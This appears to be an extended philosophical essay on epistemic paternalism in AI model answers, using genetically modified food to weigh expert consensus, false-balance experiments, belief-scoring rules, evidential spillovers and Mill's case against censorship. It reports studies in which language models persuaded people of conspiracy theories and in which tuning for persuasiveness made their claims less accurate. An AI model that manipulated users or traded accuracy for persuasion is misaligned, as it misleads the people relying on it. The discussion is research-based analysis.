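The chicken example suggests asking how many different methods the experts have used. If feeding trials, chemical tests on the new proteins and the health records of people who eat GM food all support the same conclusion, a flaw in one method can't explain the agreement. Wright (2024), in *The Value of Independence between Experts*, argues that experts are less likely to agree on something false when they make up their own minds and when they have different perspectives, because both expose a claim to a wider range of criticism.

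Experts also need a reason to look for mistakes. A scientist who proved that a common GM crop was making people ill would become famous, so scientists have an incentive to find harm if it exists. But money can create the opposite incentive. Goldman cites a study of research on new cancer drugs, in which 38 per cent of the reports sponsored by nonprofit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5 per cent of those sponsored by drug companies. A user is therefore right to ask who paid for the research on GM food, and an assistant should be able to say. Goldman adds that a bias shared by a whole discipline is much harder for outsiders to detect, because the other experts they might consult have it too.

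A third consideration is the experts' track record, which Goldman thinks may be a layperson's best evidence. Few people can work out whether there will be an eclipse in Santa Fe on a given day in 2130, but anyone there on that day can see whether it happens. Astronomers who keep getting such predictions right have earned some trust. Toxicologists have fewer chances to earn trust this way, because nothing visible happens when a food is safe. It would count in their favour if they had caught dangerous foods in the past. In the example of the soybean with the nut allergen, the researchers found a real danger, which suggests that they wouldn't call a crop safe regardless of the evidence.

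Agreement among scientists would be no evidence at all if their beliefs came entirely from negotiation with other scientists. Goldman accepts this, and says some social constructionists think scientists' beliefs do form this way. But it is hard to see how negotiation alone would lead researchers to find an allergen in one soybean and not in another.

None of this settles who, if anyone, is entitled to restrict what other people read because experts agree.

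### How much weight the majority should get

An assistant can take public opinion into account and still side firmly with the experts. Suppose the research alone supports a credence of 0.95 that GM food is safe, or odds of 19 to 1. Suppose also, rather generously, that the public's distrust is strong enough evidence to double the odds of harm. The odds of safety fall to 19 to 2, a credence of about 0.90. Public opinion would have to multiply the odds of harm by 19 to justify giving both views equal credit. An answer that gives the experts' view more credit therefore discards little or no evidence.

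Public opinion deserves more weight where people can find out for themselves whether they are right. Alexandra reports that workplace rumours tend to be accurate and become more accurate as they circulate. The subject usually matters to the people involved, several of them know something relevant, and everyone knows which colleagues are unreliable. If all the staff of a factory believe it is about to close, an assistant should take that belief seriously.

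Coady thinks this is how rumours generally work. People don't like to seem gullible, so they tend not to repeat stories they find implausible, and a rumour that has spread widely is one that many people have found plausible. Alexandra objects that people find a story plausible when it fits what they already believe, which may be false. In medieval Europe, people who hated Jews readily believed and spread the lie that Jews murdered Christian children. Claims about GM food are more like these general rumours than like the news of the factory, at least in that people who repeat them rarely find out whether they were true.

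### Reasons to mention a popular view anyway

An assistant can have good reasons to discuss a popular view whether or not the view is likely to be true. Someone who asks about GM food will probably hear from a relative, or gather from a packet of crisps, that it is dangerous. They will be better prepared if they already know what the worry is and what researchers have found about it.

Many of the people asking will hold the popular belief themselves, and an assistant that calls them mistaken owes them an explanation. They may be able to judge the explanation better than they could judge the science. Goldman observes that when one expert answers every point the other side makes and gets no answer in return, a layperson can reasonably take this as a sign of greater expertise, even without being able to check the answers. Users can notice this only if the reply includes both the objections and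 the responses to them.

How much an answer should say about a belief depends partly on how many people hold it. An assistant that covers the fear of allergies needn't cover a theory that three people believe, even if the theory is no less likely to be true. But the number of people who hold a belief is a poor guide to how much credit the answer should give it.

### Equal respect for citizens

Another argument for equal-credit answers is fairness. In a democracy, a toxicologist and a bus driver get one vote each. When a company's assistant tells millions of people that half the public is mistaken, the company can seem to be ranking citizens without having been elected to do so. On this view, respecting citizens equally requires an assistant to give their beliefs equal standing and let them settle the matter among themselves.

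The argument doesn't justify its step from equal votes to equal credibility, though it has some appeal, partly because experts and companies can be condescending. Alexandra mentions a debate about whether votes are best understood as statements, preferences or resources. If a vote expresses a preference, or is a share of political power, then giving everyone one vote implies nothing about whether everyone's factual beliefs are equally likely to be true. If a vote is a statement about what is true, the natural conclusion is Condorcet's, that the larger side is more likely to be right, which would be a reason to side with the majority rather than give both sides equal credit.

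Equal-credit answers also don't treat citizens equally, because they give each view the same standing however many people hold it. Giving each citizen the same influence would mean dividing the credit 51 to 41 on Pew's figures, and an assistant's answer about the danger of GM food would then depend on the user's country. Kelly rejects a rule that gives everyone in the world who has an opinion an equal say in what you should believe, because it throws away information about who is better placed to judge.

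An assistant can respect people equally by holding everyone's claims to the same standard. A Nobel laureate in physics who calls GM food dangerous should have to produce evidence, just as a bus driver should. The assistant can also explain its reasoning to everyone, including people it thinks are mistaken, and assume they can follow it.

The argument from equal respect is much stronger when the question is about values. Whether shops should have to label GM food depends partly on how to weigh people's wish to know what they are eating against the cost of labelling, and a degree in toxicology doesn't qualify anyone to decide that. Coady argues that there can be no moral experts, because morality is too vast a subject for anyone to know much more about it than most people do. Alexandra replies that history and law are vast too, but agrees that we don't usually let a wiser person's moral opinion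 replace our own judgement. If a user asks about labelling, the assistant can report what toxicologists have found about safety and then present the arguments on each side without ranking the people who make them.

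## Whether users come away with more accurate beliefs

Defenders of epistemic paternalism have to show that it leaves people with better beliefs. If users read an answer that gave expert-rejected beliefs about GM food less credit and ended up as mistaken as before, even slight interference would be hard to justify. Measuring the improvement takes care, because the experts may be wrong and users can become too sure of something true.

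### How to score a change of mind

Suppose experts are right about a claim with probability r, and an answer moves a user's credence in the expert view from a to b. If the experts are right, the user's credence in the truth rises by b − a, and if they are wrong it falls by the same amount. The expected gain is therefore:

r(b − a) − (1 − r)(b − a) = (2r − 1)(b − a)

If experts are right about GM food with probability 0.95, and an answer raises a user's confidence in the expert view from 0.4 to 0.8, the user's confidence in the truth rises by an expected 0.36 (0.95 × 0.4 − 0.05 × 0.4). The expected gain would be zero if the experts were right half the time, and negative if they were right less often.

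This measure is flawed because greater confidence always raises the score. Moving the user's confidence to 1 would score 0.54, although nobody has evidence that makes the safety of GM food certain. Training an assistant to maximise this score would therefore train it to exaggerate.

Squared error, a common way of scoring forecasts, avoids this. The user's expected squared error is r(1 − b)² + (1 − r)b², which rearranges to (b − r)² + r(1 − r). The answer can't affect the second term, so the error is lowest when b equals r, that is, when the user is exactly as confident as the experts are reliable. For a user who starts at 0.4, with r at 0.95, the two measures compare as follows:

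| Credence after the answer | Expected gain | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.40 (no change) | 0 | 0.350 |
| 0.50 | 0.09 | 0.250 |
| 0.80 | 0.36 | 0.070 |
| 0.95 | 0.495 | 0.0475 |
| 1 | 0.54 | 0.050 |

Overstating the case does a little harm here. A user at 1 has a slightly larger expected error than one at 0.95, though a far smaller one than at the start. The harm is much greater when the experts are less reliable. Suppose they are right with probability 0.7, as they might be about a new diet. A user who goes from 0.4 to 1 then has an expected squared error of 0.30 both before and after the answer, which is no gain on this measure, while the simpler measure shows a gain of 0.24. Stopping at 0.7 would have reduced the expected squared error to 0.21.

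An answer can also improve a user's squared-error score by making an overconfident user less sure. If a user is certain that GM food is safe, and their credence drops to 0.95 after reading about the soybean with the nut allergen, they do better on squared error but worse on the other measure. A veritist can use either one, because Goldman's ranking doesn't specify how much better a higher credence in a truth is, or how to weigh the chance that the claim is false.

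Most of the relevant experiments use neither measure. The researchers assume the expert view is correct and record how far people move towards it. This is enough to compare answers when people start far from the experts, but it can't show whether anyone has become too confident.

### True belief without understanding

Both measures depend only on how confident the user is at the end. Pritchard illustrates the implication with two identical cups of coffee, one from a reliable machine and one from an unreliable one. We want reliable machines because they make good coffee, so once the coffee is good, it doesn't matter which machine made it. If good reasoning is likewise valuable only because it leads to true beliefs, it adds no value to a belief that is already true. Someone tricked by an assistant into believing that GM food is safe would then be as well off, epistemically, as someone who reached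 that belief by following the evidence.

Pritchard thinks a veritist can accept this and still value understanding on ethical grounds. He distinguishes three kinds of paternalism by their motives. In quasi-epistemic paternalism, a developer might correct people's beliefs about GM food only so that they stop overpaying for groceries. In robust epistemic paternalism, it would do so purely for the epistemic value of the beliefs. In modest epistemic paternalism, it would want users to have epistemic goods such as understanding for their own sake, partly because these are valuable in a wider sense. He considers the modest kind easier to defend than the robust kind, because liberty is clearly valuable and it is less clear that a true belief is valuable enough by itself to justify restricting liberty.

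Promoting true belief can also conflict with promoting understanding. Pritchard imagines hiding some feature of a person's surroundings because noticing it would lead them to doubt several truths, even though it would also be a crucial step towards understanding their situation. Similarly, a user who hears about the soybean may become slightly less confident that GM food is safe, but will have a better idea of how researchers catch a dangerous crop. A developer that cared about understanding would therefore mention the soybean, even though one interested only in true belief might leave it out.

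Restricting someone's evidence may also correct one belief without making them any better at forming the next. Fratantonio (2024), in *Can Epistemic Paternalistic Practice Make Us Better Epistemic Agents?*, describes Jenny, who believes whatever she reads in a book, whether history or fantasy. Her parents remove all but one of the fantasy books. Jenny picks up a history book and reads when the Second World War ended, but she could easily have picked the fantasy book instead, so many epistemologists would deny that she *knows* the date. If her parents remove the last fantasy book, she plausibly does know it. But she is no more careful about what she believes, and would believe the next fantasy book she found too.

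An assistant that gives a one-sided answer treats the user somewhat as Jenny's parents treat her. The user may well learn that GM food is safe, but the assistant doesn't control what else they read, so they are like Jenny with the fantasy book still in the house. They have also learned nothing that would help them judge a frightening post about a different food. Fratantonio is more optimistic about weaker methods, such as nudges. A weighted answer shows the user one worry and how researchers tested it, although reading one example of good reasoning probably doesn't change anyone's reasoning habits.

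### Experiments on false balance

Psychologists have studied false balance mostly in news articles, and the best-known experiments concern the discredited claim that vaccines cause autism. Dixon and Clarke (2013), in *Heightening Uncertainty Around Certain Science*, randomly assigned 327 people to read an article that gave claims for and against a link, only claims against it, only claims for it, or an article on another topic. People who read the balanced article were less certain that vaccines don't cause autism and more likely to think that experts were divided. A statistical analysis suggested that they were less certain partly because they thought experts were divided.

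*The effect of falsely balanced reporting of the autism-vaccine controversy* (2013) used the same four kinds of article with 320 undergraduates. Those who read the balanced article were less certain that vaccines are safe and less inclined to have their future children vaccinated. An assistant's answer that gives both sides equal credit is very like the balanced article, and one that gives only the experts' side is like the article with only the claims against an autism-vaccine link. These two experiments are therefore reasonable evidence that the first kind of answer would leave users with less accurate beliefs than the second.

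The effect is probably modest. Schmid, Schwarzer and Betsch (2020) chose the sample size for their first experiment in *Weight-of-Evidence Strategies to Mitigate the Influence of Messages of Science Denialism* by assuming an effect of *d* = 0.34, based on earlier research on false balance. Here *d* is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individuals vary.

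Some experiments found weaker or less consistent effects from false balance. Koehler's 2016 review mentions a newspaper experiment in which comments from a dissenting scientist had no reliable effect on how certain the science seemed to readers. In another, reading conflicting articles made people less certain on one issue and more certain on a different one. *Trump Lies, Truth Dies?* reports survey experiments from shortly before and after the 2020 US presidential election, in which falsely balanced reports mostly had no effect on beliefs about voter fraud. People may already have made up their minds about an issue so tied to party loyalty. Distrust of GM food isn't tied to a US party, so the vaccine experiments are probably a better guide to it, but the voter-fraud result suggests that false balance doesn't always mislead.

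### When readers see both the count and the quarrel

*Can Journalistic "False Balance" Distort Public Perception of Consensus in Expert Opinion?* (Koehler, 2016) tested something close to the weighted answer, which none of the evidence so far addresses. Koehler told people exactly how many experts were on each side, then checked whether adding one quotation from each side still distorted their impression of expert opinion.

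In Koehler's first three experiments, the experts were film critics. Everyone saw how many critics had given an unnamed film a positive, mixed or negative review, and estimated the film's overall score out of 100. Some people also read excerpts from the most positive and most negative reviews, labelled as such. These people distinguished less sharply between films that critics agreed were good and films that divided critics (d = 0.29, 0.35 and 0.59). The differences in points were fairly small. In the first experiment, people gave the good films an average of 88.4 if they had read the excerpts and 90.0 if they hadn't. The largest effect came when Koehler had people rate each excerpt before estimating the film's score, presumably because this made them read the excerpts properly.

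In the fourth experiment, each person saw what percentage of a panel of economists agreed with one of four claims. For example, 93 per cent agreed and 2 per cent disagreed that a carbon tax would be a cheaper way to reduce emissions than fuel-economy rules for cars. Koehler analysed the answers of 393 of the 402 participants, leaving out those who had skipped key questions. People who also read a comment from each side thought there was less agreement on the claims that nearly all the economists accepted, and were less likely to think there was enough agreement to guide government policy. The comments made little difference on the claims that divided the panel. Showing the percentages before or after the comments had no detectable effect on how much agreement people perceived.

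Koehler measured what people think experts believe, not what they believe themselves, but the result still suggests a problem with the weighted answer. An assistant that says 88 per cent of scientists in a US survey consider GM food safe, and then describes the strongest worry about it, may make experts seem more divided to users than the percentage alone would. Koehler also expects the effect to be larger outside the laboratory, where a striking comment may attract more attention than the balance of opinion. In an assistant's reply, an anecdote about a child's rash could draw attention away from the percentage in the same way.

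Imundo and the psychologist David Rapp (2021) reached a more encouraging result about climate change. In three experiments, reading someone who denied that climate change is a problem made people think experts agreed less, even when a climate scientist's view appeared alongside. The denier's expertise made no difference. But people who then read a statement about the weight of the evidence did not lower their estimate of expert agreement, and some of their beliefs moved closer to the experts'. In Northwestern University's *The Dangers of 'Balanced' Climate Change Reporting* (2021), Rapp says the statement matters because people often have neither the time nor the skill to evaluate the information themselves.

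The two sets of experiments make different comparisons, so their results need not conflict. Imundo's suggest that a balanced account is better with a statement about the evidence than without one, which favours the weighted answer over the equal-credit answer. Koehler's suggest that quoting both sides still makes people's beliefs somewhat less accurate when they have been given the numbers, which may favour a one-sided answer that gives the numbers over a weighted one. *The influence of weight of evidence strategies* (2016) reports an intermediate result, that statements about the evidence can remove some of the uncertainty that conflicting claims create.

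How the assistant states the balance of evidence probably matters too. Koehler cites earlier work in which vague wording, such as saying that an expert was in the minority, only partly corrected the effect of false balance. He also cites an experiment in which numbers did more to correct beliefs about vaccines and autism when shown with a photograph of scientists. An assistant can at least replace "most experts" with a figure and say who was surveyed.

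Giving the experts more space may not be enough. Schmid and colleagues had participants read about an invented disease, dysomeria, and watch a mock television discussion about vaccinating against it. An opponent of the vaccine questioned its safety and the trustworthiness of health authorities. Some versions had three guests on each side, and others had five supporters of the vaccine and one opponent. Across three experiments with 887 people in total, outnumbering the opponent didn't detectably reduce the damage to people's attitudes. A warning about false balance before the discussion did reduce it, whether or not a supporter of the vaccine answered the opponent's claims.

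This bears on OpenAI's rule that an assistant should divide its attention between views according to their support. A user may not notice that one view got five sentences and the other got one, or may not know how to interpret the difference. The experiments suggest that the assistant should say outright that the evidence is unequal. But the participants were mostly university students, and the researchers avoided recruiting people who already rejected the science because they expected few of them to change their minds. A committed opponent of GM food might react differently to the warning.

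### What people learn from hearing that experts agree

The simplest thing an assistant can add to its answer is a sentence saying that experts agree. Researchers have tested such sentences many times, and the results depend heavily on which beliefs they measure. A 2022 meta-analysis of 43 experiments on climate change, GM food and vaccination found that reading about the consensus once raised people's estimates of scientific agreement by 0.55 standard deviations, but raised their own belief in the scientific facts by only 0.12. The results for GM food and climate change were very similar.

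If people's answers follow a bell curve, the average person who read the message would perceive more agreement than about 71 per cent of those who didn't, but would hold the belief itself more strongly than only about 55 per cent of them. If people's credences in the safety of GM food had a standard deviation of 0.25 (an invented figure), the message would raise the average credence by 0.03. With r at 0.95, the expected gain would be 0.027, compared with 0.36 in the earlier example.

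Other large studies have found similar results. *A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change* (Većkalov, Geiger and colleagues, 2024) included more than 10,000 people. A message about the scientific consensus had a fairly large effect in correcting their misperceptions of it (d = 0.47), but much smaller effects on their own beliefs about climate change (0.06 to 0.10). Rode et al. (2022) combined 20 experiments with 19,200 participants and found an effect of 0.09 on climate attitudes. They found no significant difference by political affiliation and little evidence that the messages backfire, even among conservatives. An assistant therefore has little reason to keep quiet about a consensus for fear of hardening a sceptic's views.

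The usual explanation for the gap is the "gateway belief model", which holds that correcting people's idea of what scientists think leads to smaller changes in what they believe and worry about, and that these changes affect which policies they support. *A meta-analytic structural equation analysis of the Gateway Belief Model* (2025) reports in its title that messages about scientific consensus increase support for public action on climate change. But Rode et al. (2021) describe the effect on people's idea of what scientists think as well supported and the effects on other attitudes as less clear, since some experiments find them and others don't. For example, someone might learn that toxicologists agree but keep their own view because they suspect that seed companies pay the toxicologists.

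Individual experiments sometimes find larger effects than the meta-analyses do. In *Highlighting consensus among medical scientists increases public support for vaccines*, van der Linden, Clarke and Maibach (2015) gave consensus messages to 163 American adults and none to a control group of 43. Those who saw the messages estimated the agreement among medical scientists at 90 per cent on average, compared with 84 per cent in the control group. They also believed less strongly that vaccines cause autism, scoring 2.15 against 3.07. With only 43 people in the control group, though, these estimates are much less precise than those of the meta-analyses.

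A statement about consensus also helps only if it is accurate. In *Changes in perceived scientific consensus shift beliefs about climate change*, participants read that scientific agreement on either climate change or GM food was high or low, or read no such statement. For climate change, the figures were 97 and 63 per cent. As the title indicates, people's beliefs shifted with the agreement they perceived. An assistant that understated the agreement on GM food could therefore make users' beliefs less accurate, and one that overstated it could make users more confident than the evidence warrants.

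Explaining why a consensus is worth taking seriously may help. In *Boosting Understanding and Identification of Scientific Consensus*, van Stekelenburg, Schaap and colleagues (2021) ran three experiments with more than 1,500 US adults who held false beliefs. Some participants learned why scientific consensus is valuable and how to recognise it before reading a news article that reported a consensus against their belief. This corrected more misperceptions about genetically engineered food than the article alone did, but it may not have worked for climate change.

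The result is useful for the GM case and relevant to Fratantonio's worry about Jenny. A user who learns how to recognise a real consensus can apply that skill to the next food scare. An assistant could teach it in two sentences, by saying that researchers with different methods and sponsors have reached the same conclusion and naming a source the user can check. It is unclear whether people would still use the skill months later.

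### Reasons compared with consensus

A weighted answer reports the expert consensus and also responds to popular worries. One experiment on GM food suggests that responding to the worries brings most of the benefit. In *Scaling up interactive argumentation by providing counterarguments with a chatbot*, Altay and colleagues (2022) gave some participants a short argument that scientists agree GM organisms are safe, which made attitudes slightly more positive than a control message did. Other participants could read replies to the most common objections, and their attitudes became much more positive. People who were most opposed to GM organisms at the start changed the most.

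The chatbot let people choose an objection from a menu and then displayed a prepared reply. It was no more persuasive than a page listing all the objections and replies. This suggests that good replies matter more than the feeling of a conversation, and that an assistant should discuss allergies rather than only mention how many scientists agree. But the researchers measured attitudes to GM organisms, which include feelings about companies and farming as well as beliefs about safety, so someone with an accurate view of the toxicology could still dislike GM crops.

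Older research on persuasion is also fairly encouraging about weighted answers. O'Keefe's 1999 meta-analysis found that messages mentioning opposing arguments tended to be more persuasive than one-sided messages if they refuted those arguments, and less persuasive if they didn't. If this holds for assistants, a weighted answer that properly addresses the worry about allergies may work better than a one-sided answer, and Koehler's result may apply mainly to answers that quote the popular view without refuting it.

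### Conversations with AI models

A modern assistant can also respond to the particular reasons a user gives. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) tested this in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* by asking 2,190 Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and their evidence for it. One group then exchanged three rounds of messages with GPT-4 Turbo, which had instructions to argue them out of the theory, while a control group talked to the model about something else. The conversations reduced belief in the chosen theory by about 20 per cent on average, and the reduction lasted at least two months.

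A 20 per cent reduction would lower a belief rated 80 out of 100 to 64. That is a much bigger change than a sentence about consensus usually produces, but it still leaves many people believing the theory. The conversations were also meant to change people's minds, which an assistant answering an ordinary question about GM food shouldn't try to do. Because the experiment tested deliberate persuasion on people who had agreed to a conversation, a three-sentence weighted answer is likely to have a smaller effect.

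*Just the facts* (2025), by the same researchers, examines which part of the conversation reduces conspiracy beliefs. The model still reduced them under most of the instructions the researchers tried, but had little effect when told to persuade people without factual evidence. This agrees with the GM experiment. It also suggests that an assistant can help a GM sceptic without flattering them or imitating their way of talking, so long as it gives them relevant facts.

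Conversation seems to have less of an advantage for vaccines. Sehgal and colleagues (2025) studied 930 parents in the United States, Canada and Britain who were hesitant about the HPV vaccine, which protects against a virus that can cause cancer. Talking to a chatbot for a few minutes increased the parents' intention to vaccinate their children, but no more than reading standard public health material did. Intentions also differ from beliefs about the evidence, since a parent can accept that a vaccine is safe and still decide against it.

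AI models can persuade people of falsehoods too. In *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026), Costello and colleagues asked about 2,700 Americans to discuss with GPT-4o a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and told the model to argue either for or against it. A version without its usual safeguards was about as good at increasing belief as at reducing it, and the standard version had very similar effects. Telling the model to use only accurate information sharply reduced its ability to promote the theories. A later conversation correcting the false claims reversed the increase in belief.

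So when an assistant changes someone's mind, that is no evidence that it has improved their beliefs. These experiments show that an AI model can make b − a large in either direction, and whether that does any good depends on r. The organic grocer's assistant could presumably talk customers *into* fearing GM corn. Requiring it to make only accurate claims would limit this but wouldn't fully prevent it, because an assistant can mislead people by choosing which true claims to mention.

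Developers who aim to persuade users may also make their assistants less accurate. *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg et al., 2025) tested 19 models on nearly 77,000 people in Britain. The models persuaded people mostly by giving them a lot of information, and the training and prompting methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate. The topics were political, so the trade-off may be weaker on a question with a well-established answer. But a developer that judged its assistant's replies on GM food by how many sceptics they converted would still risk making those replies less accurate. It would do better to reward the assistant for accuracy and accept whatever persuasion follows.

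### An experiment that would settle more

None of these experiments compares the beliefs of people who received equal-credit, weighted and one-sided answers from an assistant. The vaccine articles come closest, but newspaper readers haven't asked a question and can't ask a follow-up. People who type a question about GM food may be more open to the answer than people paid to read about it in a study, but they may also stop reading after the first sentence.

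A good experiment would give people all four kinds of reply, including the refusal, and record their credence that GM food is safe before the reply, straight after it and a few months later. It should include questions on which experts are less reliable, to show whether an answer makes people too sure. Suppose, with invented figures and r at 0.7, that a one-sided answer raised people's credence from 0.4 to 0.95 and a weighted answer raised it to 0.75. The one-sided answer would look better if researchers measured only movement towards the experts, but its expected squared error would be about 0.27, against 0.21 for the weighted answer.

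The researchers should also test understanding. They could ask participants to explain how anyone would discover that a GM crop contained an allergen. They could then show them an unfamiliar claim about a food additive and see whether they judge it any better. A one-sided answer might well leave users with beliefs as accurate as a weighted answer would, but do worse on these tests. It might also do worse once users come across the evidence it left out and wonder why the assistant didn't mention it.

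## Harm to a user's other beliefs, to dissent and to trust

The experiments on vaccines and GM food mostly recorded what people came to believe about those topics. But people use the same fact for more than one purpose, so an answer that improves someone's view of food safety can make their view of something else less accurate. Joshi (2025), in *Science Communication, Paternalism, and Spillovers*, calls such side effects epistemic spillovers, after the economists' term for harm to third parties, as when a laptop factory pollutes a river. He argues that whoever withholds evidence can rarely rule them out. His argument applies even if, like Goldman, you care only about how accurate people's beliefs are, because it doesn't assume that people have a right to run their own inquiries.

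### What Mustard doesn't tell Peacock

In Joshi's main example, Wadsworth has murdered Green, and Mustard knows it. Wadsworth's fingerprints are on the weapon, he has no alibi, and Green was about to report him to the police for insurance fraud. The evidence against Scarlett is weaker. She had been through a bitter divorce from Green, and somebody saw her leaving the mansion that evening. Mustard wants Peacock to reach the right conclusion. She already knows about the divorce, and he thinks she makes too much of it, so he doesn't tell her that Scarlett was at the mansion. Peacock correctly concludes that Wadsworth did it.

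Mustard doesn't realise that Peacock also knows Scarlett works in insurance and has gambling debts she must pay soon. Neither fact proves much alone, but together with the sighting at the mansion, they would have shown Peacock that Scarlett was part of the fraud. Mustard has therefore given Peacock one true belief while preventing her from forming another.

Whether the omission left Peacock better off depends on what she would otherwise have thought. If she would have blamed Scarlett for the murder, the omission spared her a serious mistake. If she would only have been a little less sure about Wadsworth, Joshi thinks she is probably worse off overall. He therefore treats the risk of spillovers as a reason against withholding evidence, but one that other reasons can outweigh.

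### Weedkiller on soya

The same thing could happen with GM food. Suppose tests found more weedkiller on GM soybeans that can survive spraying than on other soybeans, but still well below the safety limit. A developer might have its assistant leave out this finding because many users would notice the word "weedkiller" and ignore the limit.

A parish councillor asks the assistant whether GM soya is safe to eat and becomes rightly confident that it is. She lives beside a farm that switched to this soya two years ago, and she has noticed the sprayer out more often. But she has read that GM crops need less pesticide, which is true of some of them, so she decides she must be imagining it. She would have learned from the test results that she probably wasn't. The next month, she assures the council that the new crop has reduced spraying.

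The figures below are invented, for a case in which the soya is safe and the farm does spray more. The last column is the sum of the squared errors of her two credences, so lower is better.

| What the assistant says about the tests | Credence that the soya is safe | Credence that the farm sprays more | Total squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| The result alone | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.10 |
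| The result and the safety limit | 0.88 | 0.80 | 0.05 |

Compared with giving the result alone, the omission reduces her error about safety by about 0.05 and increases her error about spraying by 0.45. It would be worthwhile only if safety mattered at least 8.6 times as much as spraying. For the omission to be better than giving both the result and the limit, safety would have to matter about a hundred times as much as spraying.

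As Simpson notes, both Goldman and Ahlstrom-Vij think that the value of a true belief to someone depends partly on whether the question interests them. A councillor who lives next to the field may well care more about the spraying, and the developer cannot know this when it writes its policy.

### Whether an assistant can find out what a user knows

Joshi says a controller needs an adequate sense of the user's total evidence to avoid spillovers, meaning everything the user knows that bears on the questions they might ask. The same fact can support a claim for one person and count against it for another. Controllers may also be overconfident about what other people think. Joshi cites research in which supporters of US political parties overestimated how extreme the other side's views were. People who put more effort into persuading others were more likely to make this mistake.

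A broadcaster can't ask its audience anything, but an assistant could ask the councillor why she wants to know about soya, and it may remember from an earlier conversation that she lives beside a farm. It clearly has a better chance of learning what she knows. Simpson saw a practical obstacle to consulting people about their interests, because nobody could go through the whole online world one user at a time, but an assistant already talks to its users individually.

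The assistant's chance still isn't very good. Peacock would never have thought to mention Scarlett's gambling debts, and the councillor might not think of the sprayer unless someone asked about spraying. An assistant that asked "have you noticed the farm spraying more?" would have revealed much of what it meant to withhold, so it might as well report the tests. Users also won't tolerate many questions about a packet of tofu.

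A developer that trains its assistant to leave out the weedkiller tests has decided to withhold them before the conversation starts, so it is in much the same position as the broadcaster, however many questions the assistant can ask later. The assistant's real advantage over the broadcaster is that it can repair some of the damage by telling the councillor about the tests if she goes on to ask about spraying. It can't do this if she goes straight to the council meeting.

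### Facts that matter in several fields

Controllers also need expertise in every field where the withheld fact matters. Joshi calls this the problem of containment, because the effects of withholding a fact seldom stay within the field of the expert who recommended it.

Suppose seed companies' licences had for years stopped researchers from testing GM crops without permission. A toxicologist might judge that this no longer matters much for safety, because plenty of independent studies now exist, and might advise a developer to leave it out so that users don't infer a cover-up. But a user who wonders whether a few companies have too much power over seed needs to know about the licences. The toxicologist either ignores how the omission affects that user or makes a judgement about competition and farming, which are outside their field. Joshi compares making such a judgement to what Linus Pauling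 did when, after winning a Nobel Prize in chemistry, he claimed without good evidence that large doses of vitamin C could cure cancer.

Joshi doubts that any experts have broad enough expertise to escape the problem. He cites Philip Tetlock's forecasting research, in which experts on geopolitics predicted events no better than lay people, and the better forecasters tended to be less certain. The people most eager to withhold evidence may therefore be among the least qualified to do so.

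An AI model has one advantage over Pauling. It has read a great deal about toxicology, farming and competition law, so it could probably list several questions that the licences bear on. But once it has noticed that a fact matters to other questions, it has a good reason to mention it, and a sentence is usually enough.

A weighted answer can also have spillovers. Joshi imagines persuading a conservative that climate change is real by talking about the jobs and exports that green industry will bring. She may accept the science but wrongly conclude that cutting emissions costs almost nothing. An assistant that reassured people about GM food by praising its benefits to farmers could mislead them similarly. Weighted answers avoid only the spillovers caused by leaving facts out, and only for the facts they include.

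### Spillovers that do good

One objection is that missing evidence can also protect someone's other beliefs. A user who never hears about the weedkiller tests may also be spared a groundless fear of bread. Joshi replies that people are usually good at seeing what evidence shows, such as that wet streets are a sign of rain. Our mistakes about some kinds of evidence don't mean that we reason poorly in general, just as optical illusions don't mean that our eyesight is generally poor. Withholding evidence should therefore do more harm than good to people's other beliefs.

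This seems right for evidence in general, but controllers choose to withhold facts that people tend to misjudge. Someone who overreacts to weedkiller on soya might overreact to weedkiller in tap water too, so withholding the fact about soya could have good side effects. Nobody can say how often that happens without looking at particular cases.

Joshi also argues that harmful spillovers should count for more, because the person who withholds evidence is partly responsible for what follows. If Peacock tells the police nothing about Scarlett, and a court convicts the innocent Mrs White, Mustard shares the blame. Producing a beautiful mural doesn't excuse a painter whose chemicals poison a lake. This is a good reason for caution about withholding evidence, but someone who starts a panic by carelessly publishing an alarming result also bears some responsibility.

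Joshi accepts that the risk is sometimes small enough to ignore. In a criminal trial, the verdict matters far more than whatever else the jurors come to believe, and they can look into anything they like once the trial ends. Conversations about food have no such end point, so an assistant's policy of withholding evidence would have to continue indefinitely.

### Mill on silenced opinions

Withholding evidence also affects the people who would have argued from it. In *On Liberty* (1859), Mill held that silencing an opinion does harm whether the opinion is true, partly true or false. If it is true, people lose the chance to correct a mistake. If it is partly true, which he thought was the most common case, they lose whatever the accepted view leaves out. Even if it is completely false, they lose the opposition that keeps them aware of the reasons for the truth, and come to hold the truth as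 a prejudice.

A one-sided answer about GM food has three problems. If the experts were wrong, it would give users no reason to check. The popular view may also be partly true. People who distrust GM food may be right to worry about spraying or seed companies even if they are wrong about allergies, and an assistant that leaves out their view altogether leaves out those worries too. Finally, a user who reads only "yes, it is safe" couldn't defend that belief to a neighbour determined to argue against it.

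A weighted answer does better. It gives the user some reasons, along with objections they can follow up, and it lets the assistant separate the worry about eating GM food from the worry about who owns the seed. But it would not have satisfied Mill, who thought people had to hear opposing arguments from those who believed them, and not just from their own teachers with refutations attached. A weighted answer is rather like the teachers' version. An assistant could get closer to Mill's standard by linking to a serious critic of GM food, though that is a lot to ask of someone who only wants to know whether to eat it.

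Mill's argument doesn't support the equal-credit answer either. He wanted opposing views to be tested against each other in live argument, and an answer that lists both and calls them equal doesn't test them.

### The burden on a censor

Joshi, in *The Censor's Burden*, develops Mill's argument by asking how much a censor would need to know. He defines censorship as intentionally preventing people from communicating a claim, or strongly discouraging them from doing so. A journal editor who rejects a badly argued paper isn't a censor. An assistant that gives a weighted answer isn't one either, since it communicates the popular claim itself. Giving one-sided answers is a little closer to censorship, though critics of GM food remain free to publish. A developer would come much closer if it made its assistant refuse to help anyone write against GM food, or made it hide critics' work from search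 results.

Joshi mainly argues that blocking evidence against a belief takes more justification than holding the belief. You may know that you are meeting a friend at a restaurant tonight, but that doesn't entitle you to switch off your phone so that no one can tell you otherwise. An assistant may likewise be right to say that GM food is safe without being entitled to hide the next study that finds harm. Joshi thinks even a censor who reasons well and has no bias would need good grounds for believing that no important counterevidence will ever turn up, and that many people would misread any that did.

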